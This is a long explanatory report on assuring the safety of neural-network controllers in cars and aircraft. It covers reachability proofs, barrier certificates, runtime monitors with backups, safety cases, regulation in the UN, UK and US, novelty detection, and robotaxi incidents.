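### Proofs about the whole machine

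Limiting the steering angle does not show that an aircraft stays on the runway. That also depends on how the aircraft responds, and on what the camera sees next. Estornell and colleagues write the full loop as

next state = f(x, π(o(x))),

where x is the present state, such as position and speed, o(x) is what the sensors report, π is the network, and f describes how the machine moves. The reachable set of a group of starting states is every state that the machine could occupy one step later. Engineers can rarely calculate it exactly, so they calculate a larger set that certainly contains it, and then repeat the calculation from there. If none of these sets touches an unsafe state in T steps, the machine is safe for T steps from every starting state in the group.

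*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 standard problems of this kind. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car that follows another on a straight road. The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart at about 30 metres per second, and the one in front suddenly brakes. The tool must prove that for the next five seconds the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds.

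The network acts every tenth of a second, so the proof has 50 steps, and any excess in one set carries over into the next. If each step added 5% to the width, the last set would be about 11.5 times as wide as necessary (1.05⁵⁰), and it might include collisions that could never happen. Tools reduce the excess by splitting the starting states and tracking how variables move together. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) finds that these methods still scale poorly to machines with many state variables and to long periods.

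A barrier certificate has no time limit. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state. For a machine that moves in steps, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, give three conditions:

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state,
B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state,
B(next state) ≤ λ × B(x) for every state that is not unsafe,

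where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The machine starts with B at or below zero, and the third condition keeps it there at every later step. The machine therefore never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs.

Suppose that a steering network reduces an aircraft's distance from the centreline by at least 10% every second, while gusts add at most 0.1 metres. The aircraft starts within 1 metre of the line, and anything beyond 1.5 metres is unsafe. The function B = distance − 1 is then a certificate with λ = 0.9:

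B(next state) ≤ 0.9 × distance + 0.1 − 1 = 0.9 × (distance − 1) = 0.9 × B(x).

If gusts can add 0.2 metres instead, an aircraft that starts 1 metre from the line could pass 1.5 metres after seven seconds. The algebra was right, but it assumed weaker gusts. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers often have no accurate model of a complex machine, or have one too complicated to use. It also notes that failing to find a certificate proves nothing about a machine's safety, because a safe machine may have a certificate that nobody has found.

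### Larger certified regions and new obstacles

Researchers now often make the certificate a neural network as well and train it together with the controller. A verifier checks the result, and any counterexamples go back into the training data.

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, used this approach to allow for both outside disturbances and errors in the model of the machine. Their certificate V resembles a measure of stored energy and is never negative. They require that a machine starting with V no greater than a chosen level never exceeds that level, whatever the permitted disturbances and model errors. They also limit how far disturbances can push the machine off its task. At each step,

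V(next state) − V(x) ≤ γ² × disturbance² − error²,

where γ is a number that the designer chooses. Adding up the steps shows that the total squared error can never exceed γ² times the total squared disturbance, plus the starting value of V.

After training, the researchers raised the permitted level of V to the highest value at which α,β-CROWN could still prove the conditions. In simulations, the certified region had up to 78 times the volume of one from a more conventional method, which they had adapted for comparison and which replaces curved functions with looser quadratic limits. For a machine with four state variables, that would mean a region reaching about three times as far in each direction. The larger region is useful because the guarantee no longer holds if a gust pushes the machine outside it.

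A certificate can also stop being valid when a new obstacle appears in the machine's path. Lv and colleagues propose repairing it locally. Their method draws a box around the obstacle and keeps the original controller and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, it first adjusts only the certificate, then the controller as well, and retrains both if neither adjustment is enough. Further conditions ensure that the guarantee still holds when the machine crosses the edge of the box.

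The method restored the guarantee in every test, on four simulated tasks with five new obstacles, while retraining from scratch failed in most cases. The repair took tens of seconds on average, and the repaired controllers scored 16.2% lower than the originals. A car at 20 metres per second covers 400 metres in 20 seconds, so the repair would come too late for an obstacle on the road. The researchers have in mind places such as mines, where little changes but a new obstacle may stay for a long time. They also assume that a perception system reports the obstacle correctly, so the proof does not cover obstacles that the system misses.

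### Handing control to a backup

Runtime assurance needs no proof about the network. The learned controller proposes actions, and a monitor checks whether the machine is approaching a limit. If it is, a switching rule gives control to a backup that can reach a safe state from anywhere inside the limit. Engineers develop the monitor, backup and switch as conventional software, to the design assurance level the function requires. The Simplex architecture is an early version, in which a verified backup controller overrides unsafe actions.

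The switch must happen while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, and the brakes then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. The monitor must switch when

gap = reaction distance + stopping distance = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

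Until then, the network may do anything that keeps the car at or below 20 metres per second, and the backup can still stop the car in time. A good rule also keeps the backup in control until the gap is well above 50 metres, because otherwise control could switch between the network and the backup several times a second.

This guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. On a slippery road where the brakes slow the car by only 3 metres per second each second, a car that switches at 50 metres hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h. If the road is dry but the sensors first detect the obstacle at 30 metres, the impact is at about 51 km/h. A cautious designer would assume a slippery road and switch at 77 metres, but the car would then brake unnecessarily on most days.

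The choice is harder in traffic because drivers at this speed often leave a gap of about 40 metres, so a monitor that assumed the car in front was stationary would brake constantly. If the monitor instead assumes that the car in front is also moving at 20 metres per second and cannot slow by more than 8 metres per second every second, that car needs at least 25 metres to stop, and the required gap falls from 50 to 25 metres. But the assumption fails if the car in front runs into a stopped lorry.

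The monitor also needs time to calculate. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) works out the timing for a monitor that checks a barrier certificate as the machine moves. If the monitor observes the machine every ε seconds and the backup needs h seconds, the monitor must check the next h + 2ε seconds of possible motion within ε seconds. The car above needs 4.5 seconds to react and stop. With ten observations a second, its monitor would have to check the next 4.7 seconds in less than a tenth of a second.

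A runtime monitor has to check only the states that the machine could soon reach, which takes less computation than checking every state. With 100 grid points for each of six state variables, checking every state would involve a trillion points, while checking a single path would involve about 100. The monitor's task falls between the two, because it must allow for every path the machine might take. Henzinger and colleagues tried their monitor on a satellite approaching another spacecraft and found that it added little computing time.

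A reliable monitor and backup would change the sceptics' calculation. If a network proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to handle one in a million of those actions, an accident happens about once in a billion hours, which is aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. Confirming this in ordinary operation would still take about three billion hours, but engineers can instead create millions of dangerous situations in a simulator and read the backup's code. This estimate holds only if the monitor and backup fail no more often in real emergencies than in simulated ones, including when a faulty sensor has misled the network.

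### Runtime assurance in flight

The US Air Force has used this principle on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually predicts the path of an emergency climb and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When waiting longer would bring that path too close to the ground, the system takes over, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. It has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. The task suits the method unusually well, because the terrain does not move and climbing is nearly always the right response.

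In 2023, learned controllers flew the X-62A, an F-16 modified for research, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could take over at any time but did not have to during the dogfights. The aircraft could also return to its ordinary flight controls automatically if it exceeded preset limits. This is good evidence that runtime limits let engineers test an uncertified controller in flight. It is weaker evidence that such limits would make it safe to carry passengers without a pilot, because the X-62A had highly trained pilots ready to take over.

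A runtime guard can also correct actions instead of replacing the controller. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) did this on a 38-gram quadrotor that flew a figure of eight between two obstacles, indoors, in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. A hundred times a second, their system chose the permitted command closest to the flight controller's command. A command was permitted if it satisfied a barrier condition under every wind effect that the system classed as plausible.

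The quadrotor learned those wind effects as it flew. It updated its model twice a second and its estimate of the model's error ten times a second. When the estimated error was large, it kept further from the obstacles. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and it assumes that conditions do not change too abruptly. In exchange, the quadrotor did not always have to allow for the worst conceivable wind.

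Aviation already has an industry standard for such designs, ASTM F3269, first published in 2017. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on a three-year project, examines runtime assurance among other methods. It concludes that certification processes for AI in safety-critical aircraft systems still need significant advances, including new AI-specific standards.

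### Whether there is a safe state to reach

A backup needs somewhere safe to take the machine. A car can usually slow down and stop, although stopping in a fast lane creates a new danger. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, so its backup must be able to navigate, avoid traffic and land. A backup that does all this is no longer simple, and if it can do the whole job reliably, the learned controller may add little.

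Whether braking is an adequate backup depends on the aircraft's speed. If it slows by 3 metres per second every second, an aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second can stop within about 17 metres, but one that has just touched down at 67 metres per second needs about 750 metres. Over that longer distance, an aircraft pointing 2 degrees off the runway's direction will travel 26 metres sideways if the backup only brakes. Starting from the centreline, that is enough to leave a runway 45 metres wide. Braking is therefore an adequate backup for Boeing's taxiing network, but Paul and colleagues' hypothetical level A system, which steers after touchdown, would need a backup that can also steer.

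### What the monitor has to know

A monitor can enforce a limit only on something it can measure. The F-16 system has the aircraft's position and a map of the ground. A car's monitor has to find the obstacle first, and the usual way to find pedestrians is with a learned detector. If the monitor uses the same detector as the controller, it will miss the same pedestrians the controller misses.

Designers can give the monitor radar or a laser scanner, which can measure the distance to a solid object without identifying it. However, the monitor would then raise false alarms for harmless objects such as a drifting plastic bag. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false alarm in one check per million would cause an unnecessary emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving. Each stop carries some risk of a rear-end collision. A statistical detector of unfamiliar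 inputs could also trigger the switch, but it would miss some cases and raise false alarms of its own.

Runtime assurance is best suited to tasks in which staying safe takes less information than performing well. A monitor can keep an aircraft off the grass using only the aircraft's rough position from satellite navigation, whereas steering smoothly along the centreline requires a more precise estimate from the camera. On a city street, the difference in the information needed is much smaller. A laser scanner can detect a person standing at the kerb, but the car should slow down only if that person is about to step out, and judging that is the same difficult task that the learned controller already has to perform.

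## The view that an argued safety case and monitoring in service are enough

Drivers routinely judge whether a person at the kerb is about to step out, but regulators have no agreed test for this skill. Most car regulators have chosen to ask the manufacturer of a driverless vehicle to argue, with evidence, that it is safe enough, rather than set a fixed pass mark. They also audit the company and require it to monitor its vehicles on the road. Supporters of this approach accept that some dangerous conditions will be discovered only in service, and think this tolerable if the company finds them early and corrects them.

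The central document is the safety case. British regulators have long required one for nuclear sites, and extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

### How a safety case is built

A pile of test reports is not a safety case. The maker also has to supply the argument, which HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) defines as "a structured description of how the evidence is sufficiently complete and comprehensive". Engineers start with a broad claim, divide it into narrower ones until each is small enough to test, and write down what they have taken for granted. An invented fragment for a driverless car might look like this:

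| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At crossings, the car avoids pedestrians at least as reliably as a careful human driver |
| Sub-claim 1 | The car detects a pedestrian at least 40 metres away, day or night |
| Sub-claim 2 | The car can stop within 40 metres from 50 km/h, its top speed |
| Evidence for 1 | 300 night trials on a track, in which the car detected every dummy in time |
| Evidence for 2 | Braking tests: half a second to respond, then a loss of 5 metres per second every second |
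| Assumption | Nothing hides the pedestrian from the car |
| Rebuttal | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead |

The evidence for the second sub-claim is sound, because the car needs only about 26 metres to stop. The evidence for the first is weaker than it looks, because three hundred trials without a miss show only, at 95% confidence, that the car misses fewer than one pedestrian in a hundred. A miss rate close to that limit would be far too high in a busy city, so the maker would need further evidence, perhaps from simulation or a second kind of sensor.

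The rebuttal does more damage. If the pedestrian first becomes visible at 15 metres, the car travels 7 metres before it starts to brake and hits the person at about 38 km/h. Every test result in the table remains true, and the main claim is false. Engineers call a rebuttal of this kind a defeater. They could answer it by having the car pass parked vans at no more than 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, since

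10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 15 metres.

But then they need a new sub-claim, that the car recognises places where someone might be hidden, and evidence for that too.

Several standards describe what a safety case should contain. UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, lists many topics that a case for a driverless vehicle has to address, but sets no pass mark for any of them. It also calls for makers to attach measurable indicators to their claims, so that they notice when a claim stops being true. A newer international specification, ISO/TS 5083, covers design, testing and the period after deployment. According to BSI's *Safety for automated driving systems*, the specification exempts any system in operation or under development before it appeared.

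### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two closely related texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group described them as relying more on the company's safety management, its safety case and reports from service than on strict pass/fail tests.

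Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) gives the main requirement as performance "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver". More specific duties are also qualitative. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes one from the January draft: "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The law firm notes the draft contains no numerical performance requirements.

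A proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let makers choose how to decide what a careful driver would do, as long as they explain their method. It treats no single method as better than the others. Makers could, for example, compare the car with a model of a human driver or with the behaviour expected of a human driver.

The choice can decide the result. Suppose a maker models a careful driver who takes 1.2 seconds to notice a danger and begin braking. At 50 km/h, that driver covers nearly 17 metres before braking, so they hit the pedestrian behind the van at full speed. The car hits the same pedestrian at 38 km/h, so it looks better than a human. A behavioural comparison could give the opposite result, because a careful driver would have slowed down on seeing the van.

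The maker must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development through service, and have it independently audited. It must support its safety case with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. It must also show that its simulator is credible, which matters given how differently the same driving models performed in the three simulators Gao and colleagues used.

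The authority can run its own tests. Under draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), these may be virtual and may take place within the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. If the car crashes during testing, the maker must find the cause. If the driving system contributed, the maker must show before approval that it has dealt with the problem. The European Commission suggested that makers judge whether the tests cover enough by looking at the environment, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules together, because none of these can establish coverage alone.

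Once the cars are in use, the maker must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Each car also needs a recorder for safety data. Deciding what counts as an event can be difficult. Industry associations objected that several proposed triggers, including sudden deceleration, are unreliable signs of a crash in heavy vehicles.

The drafters regard the rules as unfinished. In May, a month before the vote, they listed both the safety-case requirements and in-service reporting among the provisions needing amendment or improvement. Under a later request for a new mandate, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules would go through at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts by January 2029.

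### Two texts with different legal force

Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals. It is not yet in force. A notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object, and the regulation then takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The earliest likely date is therefore the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would apply in roughly a month. A country can also accept the regulation but decline to apply it.

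Nobody can approve a car directly under the Global Technical Regulation, which falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each member is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and to give written notice if it cannot. China told the UN working group in January that its national regulation follows the draft and adds more detailed provisions. The United States supported the text, but Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy it into American law.

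### Changing the software after approval

A safety case describes one version of a system, and driverless cars receive new versions often. An older UN rule, Regulation No. 156, requires makers to check whether an update affects anything that an authority has approved and, if it does, to go back to the authority before releasing it. It is harder to decide how large a change must be before the existing safety case no longer holds, especially after retraining, which can change every weight. The drafters of the new rules left "system updates and thresholds" on their list for future work.

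Since 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit legal power to approve a plan for future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. In this "predetermined change control plan", the maker describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the risks. The maker can then release any change that follows the plan without a new application.

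For example, the maker of a network that detects eye disease might plan to support a new type of camera. The plan could require 2,000 labelled photographs from that camera, and allow release only if the retrained network finds at least 90% of the diseased eyes in them and does no worse on photographs from the older cameras. Extending the product to a different disease would normally need a new application.

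The main advantage is that the FDA and the maker agree on the test before anyone knows the result, so the maker can't choose a flattering test afterwards. But the plan's value depends on the quality of the test. Doctors can label a photograph of a retina, but a recorded drive doesn't show what would have happened if the car had steered differently. A change plan for cars that used error on recorded drives as its test would have passed six of the *ContinualDrive* updates, and all six made the planner drive worse in simulation.

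### Approval in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard similar to the UN's. In the report that preceded it, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered three standards: a car as safe as a competent and careful driver, one as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and one safer than the average driver. Some of the people they consulted thought all three were too low. Parliament chose the standard of a careful and competent driver, and added that the government must also aim, in its safety principles, to make roads safer overall.

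A vehicle first needs technical approval, where Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to play a central part. It then needs authorisation, which makes a named company responsible for how it drives itself. If nobody on board has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator must also run the service. HORIBA MIRA proposed dividing the safety case in the same way for one class of automated vehicle, with the manufacturer reporting on the system and the operator on its deployment.

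The regulator will be able to fine companies and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold relevant information, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result. Much of the scheme still needs secondary legislation, and ministers said in 2025 that they aimed to have it in place in the second half of 2027.

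### Self-certification in the United States

No American federal standard yet covers how a driverless car should drive. The government came closest to reviewing safety cases with AV STEP, a voluntary programme proposed in January 2025 that would have used independent assessors. NHTSA withdrew it on 26 June 2026, two days after the UN vote. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that companies had shown little interest in joining and that safety groups thought a voluntary scheme was too weak.

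The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill before Congress, would make safety cases compulsory for automated driving systems. No company could sell a system without a case supporting its conclusion that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". The case would have to describe the operational design domain, the hazard analyses and the maker's own criteria for acceptable performance, and explain how the car detects the limits of its domain and responds to school buses and emergency vehicles. NHTSA would have to issue a matching standard by 30 September 2027, requiring a case for each version of the software. A House subcommittee advanced the bill in February by 12 votes to 11 (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*).

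The bill requires companies to write a safety case but does not require the regulator to read it. Companies would hand it over only on request, and Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* confirms that they would need no advance approval. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety testified to the House that a draft would allow deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities" (Brooks, 2026). A truckers' association made the same complaint in a letter calling the cases "unverified assertions" by companies with money at stake (quoted in The Trucker, 2026). Both groups have interests in the matter, but they describe the bill accurately. Without routine review, a safety case mainly helps investigators after an accident.

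NHTSA itself is moving towards tests. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in July that the agency wants to define and measure "behavioral competencies" so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In September, the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* announced a national strategy that promises the first such standards. They suit American law, which requires vehicle standards to be objective. They would also settle arguments about what a careful driver does, at least in the situations tested. But a network could pass such a test and still fail in conditions the test leaves out.

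Monitoring is the more developed part of the American system. Companies must report crashes involving automated driving, and in March 2026 NHTSA moved to renew that requirement for three years in a lighter form. In May the agency opened an investigation of Avride, a robotaxi developer, after reviewing its crash reports and footage from Texas. Covington says the crashes involved changing lanes, responding to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead, and responding to objects partly blocking it. An examiner could have tested these ordinary driving skills beforehand.

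### How monitoring can find a fault early

The best argument for this approach is that it does not depend on anyone foreseeing every hazard. Researchers found the shadow problem in Boeing's taxiing network by looking for patterns in thousands of runs, and a company can do the same with data from its fleet.

Counting near misses tests a safety case much faster than counting deaths. Suppose the safety case in the example predicts that the car will detect a pedestrian too late to stop in no more than one encounter in 10,000. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each meeting 20 pedestrians a day, should average no more than about two late detections a day. If it records ten in one day, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of that many would be about one in 20,000 if the prediction were right. If each car drives 150 miles a day, the fleet would need about 20 months to cover the distance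 in which human drivers in the United States cause one death on average.

The company can then slow the cars near parked vans, or withdraw them from certain streets, while its engineers look for the cause. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes how the findings should feed back into the requirements and tests, so the safety case improves with use.

Monitoring works only if the cars record the right events. If a car never detects a pedestrian, its log will not show a late detection. Companies can find some of these cases by having people or larger models review the recordings afterwards, but nobody can review everything. Monitoring also depends on hazards causing many near misses for each disaster. If the first sign of a fault is the loss of an airliner, the operator gets no such warning, which is one reason the approach has gone further with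 cars than with aircraft.

### Who checks the argument

People who write a safety case for their own product tend to look for evidence that it is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious design flaws that had been present for years. The people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for three decades, and they had come to treat the safety case as paperwork. About 40% of the hazards they had listed were still unresolved.

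Engineers have tried to reduce this bias. Assurance 2.0, the method that the *Scalable Framework* applies to self-driving cars, requires a search for defeaters, so a reviewer can see which objections the authors considered and how they answered them. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) ties the argument to the requirements throughout the vehicle's life, which makes it harder to justify a finished design after the fact. The criminal penalties in the British Act give managers another reason to disclose bad news. These measures should reduce the bias, but they help most with objections that someone can think of.

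An outside assessor knows much less about the system than the company does. Mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's approval, makes this problem worse. In reply to a question from Switzerland, Britain said that the draft UN rules on the competence of approval authorities apply only to the country granting an approval, not to those accepting it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A city may therefore receive cars that no expert in its own country has examined. In comments on draft rules for automated vehicles, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected to relying on audits and asked for real driving tests in each country that an approval covers, to check that the car follows local traffic law. Shared guidance will help weaker authorities, but the draft does not require test laboratories to hold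 the usual accreditation.

### Who bears the risk of discovery

When a driverless car's faults are found in service, some members of the public meet them first, including pedestrians and firefighters who, unlike the passengers, did not choose to use it. In 2026 Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes traffic jams in the city on 4 July and malfunctions during a power cut. Emergency crews have also found driverless cars in their way.

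Supporters reply that waiting also allows preventable deaths. If cars with a 20% lower death rate took over 1% of American driving, they would prevent about 80 of the country's roughly 40,000 road deaths each year. That is a strong argument for cars already known to be safer, but it can't justify the first large deployment, when nobody yet knows whether they are. A company can limit the harm then by starting with few cars, low speeds and familiar streets, and expanding only when the indicators in its safety case stay within their predicted limits. The UN rules require monitoring in service. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as a beginning, and said the true test of these systems would come from operational experience.

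## Whether a system can recognise conditions it was not built for

Someone has to notice a system's failures before operational experience can improve it, and a backup helps only if something activates it in time. The views first divide over whether the system itself can detect unfamiliar conditions. Supporters of runtime limits and safety cases expect it to do so, then slow down, switch to a backup or request human help. Sceptics doubt that anyone can rely on a system to detect conditions its makers did not foresee.

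Out-of-distribution detection methods are designed to recognise inputs unlike the training data. The filter in Paul and colleagues' runway system is one example.

### How detectors work

A typical detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the network's own confidence. Suppose a network that sorts objects into cars, cyclists and pedestrians gives an image raw scores of 6, 2 and 1. The usual formula raises e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total, which gives "car" a confidence of 97.6%. The detector might raise an alarm whenever the highest confidence is below 90%.

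The percentages always add up to 100, so a network shown a kangaroo still has to divide them among car, cyclist and pedestrian, and nothing makes it divide them evenly. If a strange input doubles all three raw scores, to 12, 4 and 2, confidence in "car" rises to 99.96%. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common type of network can assign almost 100% confidence to a single class for inputs very far from its training data.

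Another approach measures distance. Inside the network, an image becomes a list of numbers called features. Engineers record each feature's average and spread over the training images, then measure how far a new image is from the averages:

distance² = ((a − average of a) / spread of a)² + ((b − average of b) / spread of b)² + …

Suppose both averages are 0, and the spreads are 1 for a and 0.1 for b. An image with a = 2 and b = 0 has a distance of 2, which is fairly ordinary, while one with a = 0 and b = 0.5 has a distance of 5, which is very unusual. But the features mainly keep information useful for the network's task, so a network that learned to find a runway's centreline may produce nearly the same features for a dry runway and a flooded one.

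Engineers can also train several copies of a network and treat differences between their outputs as a warning. D'Amour and colleagues' results give this method some support, since their copies differed most on unfamiliar images. The method fails when the copies all make the same mistake. With the driving model that learned to brake when a dashboard light came on, every copy would output a confident decision not to brake while the light was off, so engineers would get no warning.

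In benchmarks, new images are much harder to detect when they resemble the training data. In the 2023 edition of OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, a strong method called ASH scored a new image higher than a familiar one 96% of the time when the new images were very different from the training data. This fell to 78% when the new images showed objects similar to the familiar ones. On those images, using the classifier's confidence alone gave 76%, and guessing would give 50%.

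Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better versions of these methods will not remove the problem. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the image contains a feature that separates the two. Confidence measures how difficult the classification is, and distance measures how unusual the image's features are, but neither measures whether the image is of a new kind. They found that larger models, more data and training on examples of unusual images did not fix this mismatch.

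### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector catches 99% of novel scenes, raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar ones, and one scene in 10,000 is novel. A million scenes would then produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Novel scenes | 99 | 1 |
| Familiar scenes | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct, so about 99 in every 100 are false. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,000, with no loss of sensitivity.

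False alarms matter little if the car responds by slowing slightly, but much more if it stops in traffic or asks a person for help. A car that assesses a new scene every ten seconds and wrongly flags 1% of them would raise 3.6 false alarms an hour, and a fleet of 3,000 cars would raise 10,800. If each alarm took 30 seconds to answer, 90 people would have to work without a break. They would nearly always find that nothing was wrong, which would prepare them poorly for the rare real problem.

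A designer can reduce false alarms by waiting until several camera frames in a row look unusual. This works against random errors, but a shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause one in the next. Waiting also lengthens the stopping distance. At 40 mph, a car that takes half a second to respond and then slows by 3 metres per second every second on a wet surface needs about 62 metres to stop. One second of waiting raises this to 80 metres.

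### Limits on what a detector can learn

However a detector works, it raises an alarm for some set of inputs and stays silent for the rest. Novel and familiar inputs cannot differ in how often they fall into that set by more than their total variation, the measure of distribution shift used earlier, so

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation between novel and familiar inputs.

If the total variation distance between familiar and novel inputs is 0.3, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate cannot catch more than 31% of novel inputs. A better network cannot beat this limit, because the familiar and novel inputs overlap. For instance, a shallow puddle and a deep flood may produce almost the same camera image. An extra sensor can help because it changes the inputs.

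The second difficulty is that the training data contain no examples of the novel conditions the detector has to find. Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that no method can learn to detect novelty well in some quite general settings, including ones where novel and familiar inputs overlap. They also found conditions under which learning is possible, but these limit the kinds of novelty that can appear, and nobody can check in advance that a city street will stay within those limits.

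Modelling the training data and rejecting anything improbable can miss unfamiliar inputs. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues tested this approach with models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photograph they had trained on.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction avoids some of these problems by giving a weaker guarantee. It attaches a margin of error to each output without assuming anything about the network. Suppose engineers run a runway network on 999 images it did not train on, sort its errors by size, and find that the 990th smallest is 1.2 metres. If the next image comes from the same source, the network's error on it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than 1.2 metres is at least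 990 / 1,000, or 99%.

This guarantee holds only for the average image. If 1% of images show night landings, the network could exceed the margin on every one of them without breaking the guarantee. The 999 images must also be separate examples. Successive frames from one landing are nearly identical, so they count as far fewer examples.

When conditions change, the guarantee weakens by up to the total variation distance between the distributions of the old and new inputs. If that distance is 0.3, a 99% guarantee could fall to 69%. In 2021, Gibbs and Candès proposed a version that widens the margin after each miss and narrows it after successes, which keeps the long-run miss rate close to its target as conditions drift. This method requires the true answer soon after each prediction, and it widens the margin only once the network has been wrong.

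Engineers can set a detector's alarm threshold in the same way, so that no more than 1% of familiar scenes cause an alarm. This does not guarantee that any particular share of novel scenes will cause one. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of one in a million would also take about a million independent familiar scenes.

### How real systems have failed

A robotaxi can fail in an unusual situation because its software does not detect the important object, or detects it but treats the situation as ordinary. The software may also recognise that the situation needs special care but respond wrongly, or the company may announce a repair that does not work. Better novelty detection would help mainly with the first two kinds of failure. The table gives the most likely interpretation of six cases.

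| Incident | What the system did | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, Atlanta and Austin, autumn 2025 | Detected the bus and yielded, then drove on | Violations continued |
| School bus, Austin, January 2026 | Stopped and asked for help, but a remote worker answered wrongly | Came after the repair |
| Flood, San Antonio, April 2026 | Detected the water and slowed, then drove in | Cars got stuck in Atlanta a month later |
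| Power cut, San Francisco, December 2025 | Recognised dark traffic lights, but waited too long for confirmation | Result unknown |
| Motorway roadworks, Phoenix, April 2026 | Did not recognise the closure signs | Result unknown |
| Cruise collision, San Francisco, October 2023 | Detected a collision, but misclassified it | No driverless service followed |

### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had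 very likely already happened.

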